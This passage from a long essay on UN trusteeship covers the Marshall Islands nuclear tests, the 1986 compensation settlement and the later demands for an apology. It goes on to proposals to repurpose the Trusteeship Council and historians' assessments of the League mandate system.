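American lawyers debated the legality of the tests in the Yale Law Journal in 1955. Emanuel Margolis argued that the tests violated the trusteeship agreement and the freedom of the seas. Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei replied that the tests were a reasonable security measure, and that the UN had known the territory would serve military purposes when it approved it as a strategic area.

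The Charter and the trusteeship agreement offer good support for McDougal and Schlei's position on testing itself. The Charter required administering authorities to ensure that trust territories contributed to international peace and security, and the agreement allowed fortifications and closed areas. The Security Council had also received notice in 1947 of the plans for Enewetak.

Margolis's side has the better argument about what happened to the inhabitants. The clause on closed areas let the United States limit reports, petitions and visits, but it did not suspend the US duties to protect people's health and land. The Charter also applied the basic aims of trusteeship to the people of every strategic area. Rongelap and Utrik were inhabited atolls outside the test sites, and nothing in the agreement allowed the United States to expose their people to fallout. The United States could argue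 that Bravo was an accident, but that would not excuse the slow evacuation or the decision to leave people on Ailuk.

The Trusteeship Council could only make recommendations, so it could not have stopped the tests. But it could have supported India's request for a legal opinion, which would have clarified the legal position of both the United States and the islanders. Seven members voted against the request, five of them administering authorities other than the United States. An opinion on what a trustee owed the inhabitants might also have affected the territories those five administered.

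### The second petition

In early 1956 the United States announced another series of tests. A UN visiting mission under Sir John Macpherson met the Hold-Over Committee at Majuro, the capital, on 8 March. The committee put its views in writing the next day. McCool (1956), in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*, sent members of the Atomic Energy Commission the text and the planned American reply.

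The committee repeated both of its requests from 1954. It wrote that the United States had ignored the first and met the second "to some degree." The Rongelap people had good food, housing and medical care, but they were still living on Ejit, a small island near Majuro. Nobody had paid the owners of Bikini and Enewetak.

In its draft reply, the United States expressed regret that it could not yet stop the tests. It said that President Eisenhower had made the decision himself after a study of other sites, and that testing had to continue as long as there was a threat of Soviet aggression. It then used the petitioners' wording to claim that their condition had been met, declaring further tests "absolutely necessary for the eventual well-being of all the people." The petitioners had not specified who would decide whether tests were necessary, and the United States made that decision alone.

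The United States promised more thorough precautions than in 1954. The warning area would include no inhabited island, staff with instruments would measure radiation on 16 islands, and aircraft would track the radioactive clouds. It would not hold a test if fallout might reach places outside the danger area. The United States also admitted that it had settled no land claims in the Marshalls, although it had settled claims in other districts.

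India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, objected that a trust territory was not a suitable place for any country to test bombs, because it belonged to no country and was the responsibility of the UN. Burma, Syria and the Soviet Union voted with India, but they lost by nine votes to four on 29 March. Guatemala did not vote because its delegate had no instructions. The draft that became Resolution 1493 reaffirmed the 1954 resolution. It also called for urgent settlement of the Bikini and Enewetak claims and for compensation if the new tests caused losses.

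By OHCHR's count, the United States then exploded 49 more nuclear weapons in the islands, nearly three-quarters of the total. None of them exposed an inhabited atoll to anything like Bravo's fallout, so the new precautions probably helped. In late 1956 the United States also paid the people of Bikini $325,000 and those of Enewetak $175,000 for the use of their atolls, mostly through trust funds. The petitions may have hastened the precautions and the payments, but they did not end the tests, which stopped in 1958 when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban.

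### The settlement under Section 177

In the 1970s and 1980s the islanders sought compensation through American courts and negotiations. In 1979 the Marshallese parliament adopted a resolution that put the United States on notice of its liability to the people of Bikini, and the UN circulated it the next January (Marshall Islands Nitijela, 1980). The Bikinians sued the United States for the loss of their atoll, and in 1984 a federal claims court allowed much of the case to proceed.

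By then the Marshall Islands and the United States had negotiated the Compact of Free Association, under which the islands became self-governing and left their defense to the United States. Marshallese voters approved it in 1983 with 58 percent of the vote. The United States considered the trusteeship over the islands to have ended when the compact took effect on 21 October 1986, but the Security Council did not formally end it until December 1990.

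In Section 177 of the compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for losses from the tests. Under a separate agreement carrying out this section, the United States paid $150 million into a fund, and the Marshall Islands accepted this as full settlement of all claims, "past, present and future." The agreement also barred Marshallese citizens from suing the United States over the tests.

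The two governments expected the fund's investments to pay out $270 million over 15 years, most of it directly to the people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik. The agreement fixed the amount of money before anyone had measured the damage. It provided only $45.75 million for awards by the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the Marshall Islands set up in 1987 to decide individual and community claims.

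The tribunal assessed more than $2.3 billion in claims, about fifty times what the agreement had set aside for its awards. Rongelap's property award alone was just over $1 billion. The fund has run out, and no claimant received full compensation. The people of Bikini and Enewetak received less than 1 percent of their awards for land.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about how clean the land should be. The tribunal adopted the limit that the US Environmental Protection Agency used for contaminated sites in the United States, 15 millirem of extra radiation a year. The US Department of Energy compares the islands with an international safety standard of 100 millirem and says that doses are now below it. Less land needs cleaning under the looser standard, so the bill is much smaller. It is hard to see why the Marshallese should accept a weaker standard than Americans had, but the $2.3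 billion reflects the choice of standard as well as past harm.

The dispute about waste on Runit, an island in Enewetak Atoll, is similar. In the late 1970s American workers put contaminated soil and debris into a bomb crater there and covered it with a concrete dome. They did not line the bottom of the crater, and groundwater moves in and out with the tide. The Department of Energy argues that leaks would make little difference because the lagoon already contains far more radioactive material than the dome. This may be right, but it is unlikely to reassure the people who fish there.

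### The courts and Congress

After the compact took effect, American courts dismissed the lawsuits. In *Juda v. United States*, the claims court held in 1987 that the settlement had removed its power to hear them. Judges also reasoned that nobody could yet know whether the new tribunal would provide adequate compensation. When the people of Bikini sued again, they could show that it had not, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2009 because the settlement still barred it.

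Under the settlement, the Marshall Islands could seek more compensation only by petitioning Congress, and only if it discovered losses after 1986 that nobody could reasonably have identified earlier and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate." It filed a petition in September 2000, citing newly declassified documents and newer science. A State Department group concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the conditions. Congress has never acted on it, and the agreement does not oblige Congress to pay even if the conditions are met.

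The United States holds that the settlement is full and final. This position has a reasonable basis, since an elected Marshallese government signed the agreement and voters approved the compact that contained it. Settlements exist to end disputes, and neither side can normally reopen one just because the damage turned out to be larger than expected. The United States also says it has provided about $850 million to the affected communities, including payments made before the compact.

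But the two sides did not negotiate as equals, because the United States was still the trustee and held most of the records on fallout, many of them secret. In English law, a beneficiary who releases a trustee from a claim is normally bound only if they knew the relevant facts. The declassified records show that fallout reached more atolls than the four named in the settlement. Under the ordinary rules for trustees, this would be a strong reason to reopen the agreement.

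Nauru could sue Australia over mined land in 1989 because its leaders had refused in 1967 to sign a clause giving up that claim. The Marshall Islands signed away its claims over nuclear testing. It also had no court outside the United States where it could sue, because the strategic trusteeship agreement contained no clause on lawsuits and the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985 and 1986. When the Marshall Islands tried to sue the United States at the ICJ in 2014 over nuclear disarmament, the United States did not consent.

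New agreements that took effect in May 2024 give the islands more economic aid until 2043, including $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million for better access to documents on the tests. OHCHR notes that the agreements leave the 1986 settlement unchanged and are not presented as reparations.

### The demand for an apology

With the legal routes closed, Marshallese leaders have increasingly asked the UN to admit fault. President Hilda Heine told the General Assembly in 2024 that it should adopt a resolution apologizing for the failure to heed the petitioners, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. When she repeated the demand on 24 September 2025, Heine (2025) called the 1954 and 1956 resolutions the only case in which a UN body had "so explicitly allowed nuclear detonations," and noted that the Trusteeship Council was due to meet in December.

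It is fair to say that the Council "allowed" the tests, but "authorized," the word Heine had used the year before, is too strong because the United States did not need the Council's permission and would almost certainly have continued without it. The Council's fault was that, already knowing from Bravo what could go wrong, it twice accepted the US government's assurances about its own tests and would not let a court examine them.

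On 11 December 2025 the Trusteeship Council received a letter from the Marshall Islands' ambassador to the UN. When the Council met the next day to elect its officers, the British chairman, James Kariuki, mentioned the letter under other business. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025), he proposed that the Council's presidency consult the Marshallese delegation about "this request." No member asked to speak, and he closed the meeting.

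France became president of the Council at that meeting, and Britain became vice-president. The Council now has only five members and no veto, so three votes could pass an apology even if the United States opposed it. But Britain and France would be apologizing for Resolution 1082, which they sponsored with Belgium.

At an April 2026 conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Marshall Islands' ambassador, John Silk (2026), reminded governments that at conferences in 1995 and 2000 they had recognized a special responsibility toward former trust territories harmed by nuclear tests. That September, Heine again called for a UN apology (PINA, *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology*, 2026).

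OHCHR presented its second report to the Human Rights Council on 1 October. In its 2024 report, it had already urged the United States to consider a formal apology and full reparation, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. In the new report, OHCHR also addressed the UN's own role, recommending that the international community, acting through the Trusteeship Council, consider steps to acknowledge and apologize for the tests' effects on human rights. It asked the United States to declassify its remaining records, including data on radiation exposure. It also found that the 1986 settlement did not cover harm to future generations, moral damage or environmental degradation.

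The United States had left the Human Rights Council the year before and did not take part in the debate. The Marshallese delegation asked how there could be justice "when we are told by those responsible that the matter is settled."

On 7 October the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on the Marshall Islands by consensus. It asks OHCHR to keep providing technical help in addressing the damage to health, human rights and the environment, according to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026). Samoa, a former trust territory, introduced the text for a group of Pacific states. Its ambassador, Nella Pepe Tavita-Levy, told the Council that the Marshallese "did not ask to be placed under the UN trusteeship," and that the UN still had a duty to them.

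## The Trusteeship Council since 1994 and proposals to give it new work

Palau was the last part of the strategic area to leave trusteeship, mainly because of a dispute over nuclear weapons. Its constitution allowed them into the country only if 75 percent of voters agreed, and the United States would not accept a compact that kept out its nuclear-armed ships. Seven votes between 1983 and 1990 failed to settle the matter. Palauans lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 1992, and in November 1993 about 68 percent of voters approved free association with the United States.

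Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its operations on 1 November. On 10 November the Security Council unanimously confirmed that Palau's trusteeship had ended, according to the United Nations' *3455th Meeting* (1994).

### Five members and a short agenda

On 25 May 1994 the Trusteeship Council dropped the rule that it had to meet every year. According to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*, it now meets when it or its president decides, or when the General Assembly, the Security Council or a majority of its members asks. The French delegate told the Security Council that this change cut the cost to almost nothing without ruling anything out. He advised governments to "think twice" before removing the Council from the Charter.

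Only the five permanent members of the Security Council still belong to the Trusteeship Council. The last other member, Australia, left at the end of 1975, after New Guinea became independent. The five meet about every two years to elect a president and a vice-president, and in recent years Britain and France have alternated between the two posts.

The session of 12 December 2025 is typical. According to the United Nations transcript, James Kariuki of Britain, the outgoing president, read out the nominations of Jay Dharmadhikari of France for president and himself for vice-president. Nobody objected, and both were elected. Kariuki then noted the Marshall Islands' letter and adjourned. The Council had changed its rules at its 1,705th meeting, in May 1994, and this was its 1,720th, so it has met 15 times in 31 years.

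### Malta's plan for the common heritage

Malta wanted to give the Council new work. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, had proposed that the UN treat the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind," which no state could claim and whose resources should benefit everyone. Guido de Marco, Malta's foreign minister, extended this idea in September 1991, at the end of his year as president of the General Assembly. In *A Renewed Trusteeship Council* (1999), he recalls proposing that the Council keep its role under the Charter and also hold in trust the environment, the resources of the sea, the climate and the rights of future generations.

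Under this plan the Council would have coordinated the work of other bodies rather than run anything itself. Separate bodies already dealt with the seabed, climate science and sustainable development, but Malta complained that they worked with almost no coordination. It compared these subjects to new trust territories and the bodies to their administrators. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a scholar of ocean law, drafted a new Article 88 of the Charter for this purpose. The Council would hold the principle of common heritage "in sacred trust," monitor compliance with it and report violations to the General Assembly.

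UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said in 1994 that he preferred to abolish the Council. Malta responded by putting the Council's future on the General Assembly's agenda. In the explanatory memorandum, *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle*, Cassar (1995) argued that governments should consider transforming the Council before they abolished it. The Assembly debated the matter that November. Italy and Nicaragua favored the idea, and Afghanistan added that the Council could help the UN prevent genocide. New Zealand's delegate thought the Council should be "quietly put to sleep forever," according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Proposals Range from Disbandment to New Mandate* (1995).

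The Assembly only asked governments for written comments, and 19 of its 185 members had replied by June 1996. The United Nations' *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle* (1996) prints their answers. Eleven wanted to abolish the Council or saw no reason to keep it. Malta, Lesotho and Nicaragua supported the new mandate, while Italy, Slovenia and Sweden were willing to consider something like it. Pakistan wanted the Council to continue in some form. Norway doubted that abolishing it was worth amending the Charter.

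Most of the eleven wrote that the Council had finished its job. Belarus added that a guardian of the common heritage would duplicate the UN's environmental and maritime agencies. Antigua and Barbuda had campaigned to preserve the common heritage, yet thought an existing committee of the Assembly could do the work. Malta had a fair point that nobody looked at these subjects together, but it had not shown that the Trusteeship Council was the right body to do so.

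The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group led by Ingvar Carlsson of Sweden and Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, also supported the idea in its 1995 report, *Our Global Neighbourhood*. The commission wanted the Council to exercise trusteeship over the "global commons," meaning the atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national borders and the natural systems that support human life. It went further than Malta by proposing that the Council administer the main environmental treaties.

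### From Annan's reform to the 2005 summit

Kofi Annan succeeded Boutros-Ghali in January 1997 and reversed his predecessor's position. That July, in his first major reform plan, Annan proposed what a United Nations (1997) press release called "a new concept of Trusteeship." Member states would use the Council to exercise collective trusteeship over the global environment, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The Council would also connect the UN with private and voluntary organizations working on these problems.

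Annan wrote in a March 1998 note, *A new concept of trusteeship* (United Nations, 1998), that many bodies dealt with parts of the environment, but no high-level forum took a long-term view of the whole and advised governments on it. He wanted a council that would fill this gap without overlapping with existing bodies. The note was less than two pages long, and he left the details to a task force led by the head of the UN Environment Programme.

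The United Nations' *Reform of Organization Is Well on Its Way, Secretary-General Tells Assembly* (1998) reports that when the Assembly took up the note in April, Colombia, speaking for the developing countries, said that a full session was not the right place to negotiate long-term changes and asked for working groups. In 1999 the Assembly left the Trusteeship Council unchanged and set up a yearly forum for environment ministers, which met part of the need without an amendment.

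In September 2003, Annan thought governments could review the Council's role in light of the UN's newer responsibilities, according to UN News' *‘Time is ripe’ to reform UN institutions, Annan tells world leaders* (2003). But by March 2005 he was recommending that they abolish it. At the World Summit that September, governments agreed that the Council had no functions left and that they should delete Chapter XIII, which establishes it, from the Charter. They did not propose deleting the trusteeship system, so a new trust territory would have had no Trusteeship Council to supervise it.

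Governments have never carried out this decision. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment to the Charter, and then two-thirds of all member states must ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments last amended the Charter in the early 1970s. Few want to go through national parliaments to remove a body that costs almost nothing, and many would rather save the effort for reforming the Security Council, though they cannot agree on how to do so.

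The United States anticipated part of this problem in 1996, when it argued that governments should treat abolishing the Trusteeship Council as a routine legal matter and keep it separate from any plan for a new body, which would be complicated and political. It recommended the procedure that the General Assembly had just begun for the Charter's obsolete clauses on "enemy states" (the losers of the Second World War), which have not been removed either.

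### Future generations

António Guterres revived the idea of using the Council in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. He invited states to consider making it available as a forum "to act on behalf of succeeding generations" that could also advise on governing the global commons. The Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organization, quotes this passage in *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* and wants to amend the Charter to make the Council a trustee for future generations. Guterres's wording was more cautious, since an advisory forum has no duty to act in anyone's best interests.

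In September 2024, governments adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The declaration takes note of Guterres's plan for a special envoy and schedules a high-level meeting for the Assembly session that begins in 2028. Neither text gives the Trusteeship Council a new role, although the 2021 proposal would have made it a permanent body representing future generations.

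Scholars and campaigners still propose versions of Malta's plan. Desai (2021), an Indian professor of international law, argues for reviving the Council as trustee of the environment and the global commons for present and future generations. The Global Governance Forum, a group that has drafted a second UN Charter, would replace the Council with an Earth System Council. This would avoid having to fit a new mandate into rules written for colonies, but governments would have to agree on a whole new Charter.

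### What the Charter allows

The Council's functions in Articles 87 and 88 concern trust territories, and Article 86 fixes its membership. The proposals therefore face quite different legal obstacles:

| Proposal | Needs a Charter amendment? |
|---|---|
| Supervise a colony that the governing state places under trusteeship | No. Article 77 still allows this. |
| Hold informal debates on oceans or future generations | Probably not, if the five members agree. |
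| Supervise the global commons, or add members for that purpose | Yes |
| Place a UN member state under trusteeship | Yes, because of Article 78 |
| Abolish the Council | Yes |
| Create a separate forum for future generations | No. The General Assembly can set up its own subsidiary bodies. |

The General Assembly could therefore set up a new body to do most of what Malta, Annan and Guterres wanted from the Trusteeship Council. That body would not be a principal organ, but it could have members from every region, so it is hard to see why governments would choose the more difficult route of giving the Council new work.

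The existing Council would also be an odd choice of trustee. China and the United States, two of its five members, emit more greenhouse gases than any other countries. Sweden recognized in 1996 that a transformed Council would need different members. Electing them would make the Council more representative, but every government that might win a seat has an interest in using the atmosphere and the sea. The old Council, by contrast, had members that governed no trust territory and could criticize those that did. A committee of independent experts, like the Permanent Mandates Commission, would have a smaller conflict of interest, though governments could ignore its advice as they ignored the Commission's.

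It is even less clear who would speak for the beneficiaries. People in a trust territory could petition the UN, contradict their administrators in New York and eventually form a state of their own, but people who have not been born can't do any of this. Annan wanted to bring in civil society, and Guterres spoke of a "multi-stakeholder" body. The South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, reviewed Annan's plan in *A Commentary on "Renewing the United Nations"*, written for the Group of 77. It warned that his definition of civil society was loose enough to include the media and big business, and that well-funded groups from rich countries might dominate. Future generations could not dispute a company's or campaign group's claim to speak for them.

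### Why former colonies distrust the word

Belarus reminded the UN in 1996 that many states associated the Council with the colonial past. The association is understandable because colonial governments had used the language of trusteeship to argue that other peoples were not ready to govern themselves. But none of the other ten governments that opposed keeping the Council gave this reason. Lesotho, a former British protectorate, praised the Council's record and supported the new mandate.

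The South Centre's commentary helps to explain why developing countries objected less to a trustee for the oceans than to one for their own people. The Centre called trusteeship over the environment and the commons an "important proposal" and wanted to broaden it into a defense of the public interest. It was much more suspicious of plans for the UN to take greater responsibility for "failing" or "misbehaving" states and to shape how they were governed. It argued that such plans would reduce the sovereignty of poor countries, while the UN could do little about the conduct of powerful ones.

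### Failed states and Article 78

Malta's plan also covered people. Cassar's memorandum proposed that the Council help protect citizens whose state had collapsed, and de Marco later wrote of holding their rights in trust. Others had made bolder proposals. *Saving Failed States*, an article by the former American diplomat Gerald Helman and the lawyer Steven Ratner in the winter 1992–93 issue of Foreign Policy, compared a collapsed state to a person who cannot manage their own affairs and needs a guardian. It suggested three levels of help: the UN could advise a government, take over some of its functions, or govern the country directly under a form of trusteeship.

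Article 78 of the Charter is an obstacle to the last option because it excludes territories that have become UN members from the trusteeship system, on the ground that relations between members rest on "sovereign equality." The drafters had in mind Syria and Lebanon, which joined the UN in 1945 while French troops were still in both countries and the mandates had not formally ended. The article now applies to 193 states. Article 78 would not have prevented a trusteeship for Gaza, since Palestine is not a UN member, but the Security Council chose the Board of Peace instead.

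Article 78 bars only trusteeship under Chapter XII, so UN members can still come under other kinds of foreign administration. In Cambodia, a UN member, a UN mission supervised key ministries in 1992 and 1993 under a peace agreement. In Bosnia, also a member, an international official called the High Representative gained the power in 1997 to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The Charter therefore rules out, for member states, the form of international government that comes with a right of petition and regular visiting missions, but governments have used other forms with weaker supervision.

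This is a reason to take the proposals for trusteeship seriously. If outsiders are going to run a country anyway, its people are better off with someone to complain to. But the proposals have two problems that better supervision would not solve.

One difficulty is consent. Helman and Ratner wanted the host state to agree wherever possible, but a country without a government has nobody who can clearly agree on its behalf. In Somalia in 1992, the choice would have been between armed factions. A Security Council decision could replace consent, but the five permanent members would then both impose the trusteeship and, under the present Charter, supervise it.

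The plan's underlying assumption is also a problem. Ruth Gordon, an American law professor, argued in *Saving Failed States: Sometimes a Neocolonialist Notion* (1997) that such proposals revived the old belief that some peoples, mainly in Africa, could not govern themselves. Helman and Ratner could answer that saying a government has collapsed in a civil war does not imply that its people are unfit to govern themselves. Still, outside administrators can use a temporary breakdown to justify staying, and any plan of this kind has to address who decides when the country has recovered.

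Past trusteeship offers little evidence for or against reviving it. Somalia and Rwanda had both been trust territories, and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda made the case for outside protection seem urgent. Somalia's collapse and the Rwandan genocide came some three decades after independence, too late to be blamed simply on trusteeship, but they make it difficult to present another period of trusteeship as a proven cure.

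In the final document of the 2005 summit, the United Nations' *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, governments instead accepted a responsibility to protect their populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If national authorities are "manifestly failing" to do this, the Security Council can act, case by case. This provides a basis for intervention but does not settle who should govern a country afterward or whom its inhabitants could petition.

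### The decolonization committee

The UN still supervises colonies that never became trust territories, though more loosely. In 1961 the General Assembly set up what is now the Special Committee on Decolonization to monitor how states applied Resolution 1514, the Assembly's declaration on colonial independence. The committee reviews conditions in 17 territories each year, hears petitioners, and sends visiting missions if the governing state agrees. Britain governs ten of the territories, including Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands. The United States governs Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands, France governs New Caledonia and French Polynesia, and New Zealand governs Tokelau. Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls, is by far the largest.

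Malta noted in 1996 that a governing state could still place such a territory under trusteeship. No state has done so, and many inhabitants would probably object. Falkland Islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 in 2013 to remain a British territory, and Gibraltar's government has repeatedly asked the UN to take it off the list. No territory has left the list since East Timor became independent in 2002. Critics can reasonably ask whether the committee still serves people who have chosen their present status, but it is more useful to those who have not had that choice, such as the people of Western Sahara, where the UN has been promising a referendum since 1991.

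The United States has called for the committee's abolition. Unlike the idle Trusteeship Council, the committee has no protection in the Charter, so the General Assembly could abolish it by a vote. The governing states would still have to send the UN information about their territories under Chapter XI, but the inhabitants would lose a body that examines that information every year and hears their views.

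## How historians and lawyers judge international supervision

Scholars broadly agree that the Permanent Mandates Commission could not force a government to do anything. They disagree about whether people in a mandate were still better off than people in an ordinary colony, and about whether supervision helped to end colonial rule or let it survive in another form.

### Were mandates governed better than colonies?

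Michael Callahan, an American historian, argues that mandate status restrained Britain and France in Africa. The bookseller Powell's synopsis of his two-volume history lists the effects as less militarism, more equal trade, more emphasis on African interests, and an end to the extension of European sovereignty. In a collection of essays that Mulaj reviews in *Imperialism on Trial*, Callahan argues that the governments complied because British and French leaders of the 1930s linked the "sacred trust" to the survival of the postwar peace and the rule of law.

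The terms of the class B mandates make the effects on trade and troops plausible, but the claim about African interests needs a comparison with territories without international supervision.

Susan Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that mandates were not generally governed better than colonies. The famine in eastern Rwanda is one of her examples. According to *The Guardians*, Gallagher's (2015) review of Pedersen's book, pressure from the Commission made Belgium provide food. But Belgium also used local leaders, almost all Tutsi, to force Hutu to grow crops, and defended this in Geneva as native tradition. By 1930, 40,000 people had died and another 100,000 had fled.

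Pedersen thought the mandates varied too much for a comparative study, so she followed the issues that caused trouble in Geneva rather than measuring how mandates differed from colonies. If a governor quietly dropped a harsh policy to avoid questions there, the case would probably not appear in her book. Her evidence shows that supervision often failed, but it can't show how often supervision deterred such policies.

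Ralph Bunche, an American political scientist who later worked for the UN, compared the mandate of French Togoland with the neighboring colony of Dahomey (now Benin) in his doctoral research in the early 1930s. The two made a good comparison because France governed both. By most accounts, he found little difference in how France ruled them.

Comparing Tanganyika with Kenya is more favorable to the mandate system. Bentwich (1934) reports in *The development of the "B" and "C" mandates* that Tanganyika's government let Europeans have land only if it was satisfied that Africans did not need it, and only for up to 99 years. In Kenya, settlers could get 999-year leases, and the government reserved the best highlands for whites. Tanganyika had about 6,000 Europeans, while Kenya had about 17,000 in a smaller total population. Bentwich, who had been attorney general of Palestine under the British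 mandate, was sympathetic to the system.

But mandate status alone does not explain this difference. Uganda, a British protectorate with no League supervision, had few settlers. South Africa gave much of the land in South West Africa to whites, even though the territory was a mandate. The wording of the mandates may have mattered, since class B mandates, unlike class C mandates, protected native land. Timing mattered too, because white settlement in Kenya was well under way before the League existed.

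The dispute over "closer union" in East Africa is better evidence because officials recorded their reasons. In 1928 a British commission recommended a federation of Tanganyika, Kenya, Uganda and Nyasaland (now Malawi), which Kenya's settlers hoped would become a self-governing dominion. According to Hansard (1930), Britain sent its own conclusions on the plan to the Mandates Commission that year. A committee of both houses of Parliament advised against federation in November 1931. Callahan's *Mandates and Empire* covers the dispute in the last chapter before its conclusions.

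The mandate was an obstacle to the plan to federate Tanganyika with Kenya and Uganda. The parliamentary committee noted that Britain could not change the mandate's terms without the League Council's consent, and would also have to consult the United States under a 1925 treaty. But Bentwich reports that the committee gave other reasons for waiting, including a lack of money and poor transport. African witnesses from Tanganyika and Uganda also did not want closer ties with Kenya, and Uganda stayed out of a federation even though it was not a mandate. William Rappard still worried that the Commission stood at "the top of a slope." Britain went ahead with a customs union and a postal union.

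Supervision therefore made federation harder, but was probably not the main reason it failed. A later case suggests that supervision could still make a difference. In 1953 Britain joined Nyasaland and Northern Rhodesia, neither of them a trust territory, to settler-ruled Southern Rhodesia despite strong African opposition, and that federation lasted ten years.

This is little evidence for a system that covered fourteen territories. Systematic comparisons of wages, health, schooling or land loss between mandates and similar colonies are hard to find. According to 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Colonial Administration (Africa)*, recent scholars have paid less attention to differences in administration than to international changes.

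### Did publicity weaken empire?

Pedersen argues that the system mattered because of the publicity it created, whether or not it improved government. In her account, the mandatory powers expected the hearings in Geneva to show how well they ruled, but the publicity helped their opponents. In her interview with Shenk, she says governments discovered that they could win militarily in places such as Syria and still lose diplomatically. Some concluded that staying was not worth it.

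Her most original evidence concerns Germany, which joined the League in 1926. Since Germany could not get its colonies back, the system gave it a selfish reason to hold rival powers to the rules. It insisted that the mandatories were not sovereign, that trade had to be open to all, and that the territories should become independent as soon as possible. German officials admitted privately that they would have argued differently if they still had colonies.

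That pressure did not last long. Germany announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933, and from 1934 the full Assembly no longer debated the Commission's reports, so they received less attention.

Publicity did not always push governments toward self-rule either. Pedersen said on the German history podcast *Genf 1920* that Britain took longer to recognize that it could not reconcile the two sides in Palestine because the Commission insisted on Jewish immigration.

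Reviewers have mostly questioned how much the talk in Geneva achieved. In *Guarding The Guardians*, Satia readily accepts that mandatory powers had to say they were governing differently. She considers Pedersen's further claim, that this talk changed events in particular places, much more original. Greenberg wonders whether the performances in Geneva mattered when officials in the territories went on using violence.

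The British Labour Party is a difficult case for Pedersen because it should have been among the first to lose confidence in empire if international supervision had steadily worn that confidence down. In Mulaj's summary of an essay by the historian R. M. Douglas, Labour instead came out of the Second World War seeing the empire as a model rather than an embarrassment, and judged international accountability by whether it helped British policy.

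Pedersen can answer that the League weakened the case for empire without persuading everyone at once. She concedes that persuading the rest took the Second World War and many anti-colonial struggles. This concession makes her argument more believable but harder to test, because independence might have come at about the same time without the League.

### The science of colonial administration

Quincy Wright expected supervision to work through knowledge more than embarrassment. In his 1930 book on the mandates, he argued that the Commission could compare reports from very different territories, find out which policies worked and turn them into standards. He called this "a science of colonial administration" and thought it was probably the system's most important contribution. Wright also believed that humane government was profitable. He wrote that administrators such as Frederick Lugard had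 studied Africans' welfare "with highly gratifying economic results."

In *International Institutions and the Colonial Origins of Law and Development*, Anghie (2016) quotes the same passages as evidence against the system. He argues that the Commission understood "well-being and development" mainly in economic terms and treated the inhabitants as a labor force to make more productive. In its questionnaires, the Commission asked whether there were enough workers for economic development and how employers recruited them. Kunio Yanagita, its Japanese member, suggested leaving minor functions to chiefs, who would be "content with the empty title and the modest stipend."

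One of Anghie's examples is Tanganyika, where Britain abolished the tribute and labor that chiefs had demanded, introduced a poll tax, and used part of the proceeds to pay the chiefs salaries. The Commission approved. The change relieved the chiefs' subjects of one burden, but in Anghie's view it also turned the chiefs into officials and freed their subjects to work for employers.

Ruanda-Urundi borrowed to pay for public works that mainly served Belgium. When Commission members questioned the size of the debt in 1935, Belgium's representative answered that mineral wealth would cover it. Mining of gold and tin ore had doubled in a year. Repaying the loans required more mining, which required more African workers.

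Anghie concludes that the system prepared territories for sovereignty while leaving control of their economies with outsiders. He regards the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as its successors because rich countries control both institutions, whose experts tell poor countries how to develop.

Pedersen told Finck that the Commission agreed that contracts made under a mandate would remain binding after it ended, and that equal trade let Japan destroy Syria's silk industry. According to Mulaj, the historian Elizabeth Bishop argues that Palestine's new borders cut it off from a regional economy, and that this damage outweighed any benefit from oversight.

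Colonies without international supervision also had poll taxes, export railways and foreign-owned mines, so supervision did not create these economic relations. This is the main difficulty for Anghie's argument. He answers that an international body made colonial methods look neutral and scientific, which helped them outlive the empires. The World Bank's methods do resemble the Commission's, but he offers less evidence that the Bank learned them from the Commission. Unlike Ruanda-Urundi, which could not refuse Belgian rule, a government can also refuse a loan, though refusing often has serious consequences.

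Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, traces his argument to his work as a research assistant on Nauru's inquiry into phosphate mining. The island's history partly supports his argument, since supervisors in Geneva and New York asked questions for decades without getting the mining accounts disclosed. But the Trusteeship Council's recommendation of an independent adviser helped the Nauruans more than triple their royalty. Anghie acknowledges that the system helped Nauru and Namibia become independent states, and that dependent peoples learned to use it for their own ends.

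### Race and equality

Adom Getachew, a political theorist, argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that racial hierarchy was part of the League's design. In her account, Woodrow Wilson and Jan Smuts turned self-determination into something that non-white peoples had to earn. She points to Ethiopia and Liberia, which were League members but had to answer for slavery and forced labor in ways that threatened their independence. The mandates, meanwhile, allowed white governments to use forced labor for public works. Italy cited slavery to justify invading Ethiopia in 1935.

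The historian Mark Mazower makes a related argument in *No Enchanted Palace* (2009), that UN founders like Smuts expected the organization to protect empires. Smuts helped write the preamble to the Charter while leading segregated South Africa. India began to change the UN's role in 1946, when it won the General Assembly's support against South Africa's treatment of its Indian population.

At least two members of the Commission questioned the assumptions that the League's founders shared with others of their time. William Ormsby-Gore, its first British member, responded to claims that Africans could not govern themselves by asking, "How do you know?" Leopoldo Palacios, a Spanish member, thought the Samoan Mau was much like the national movements in the Baltic states. Their views show that the Commission could have responded to the Samoans differently, though Pedersen, who describes both men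 to the Toynbee Prize Foundation, considers them rare exceptions.

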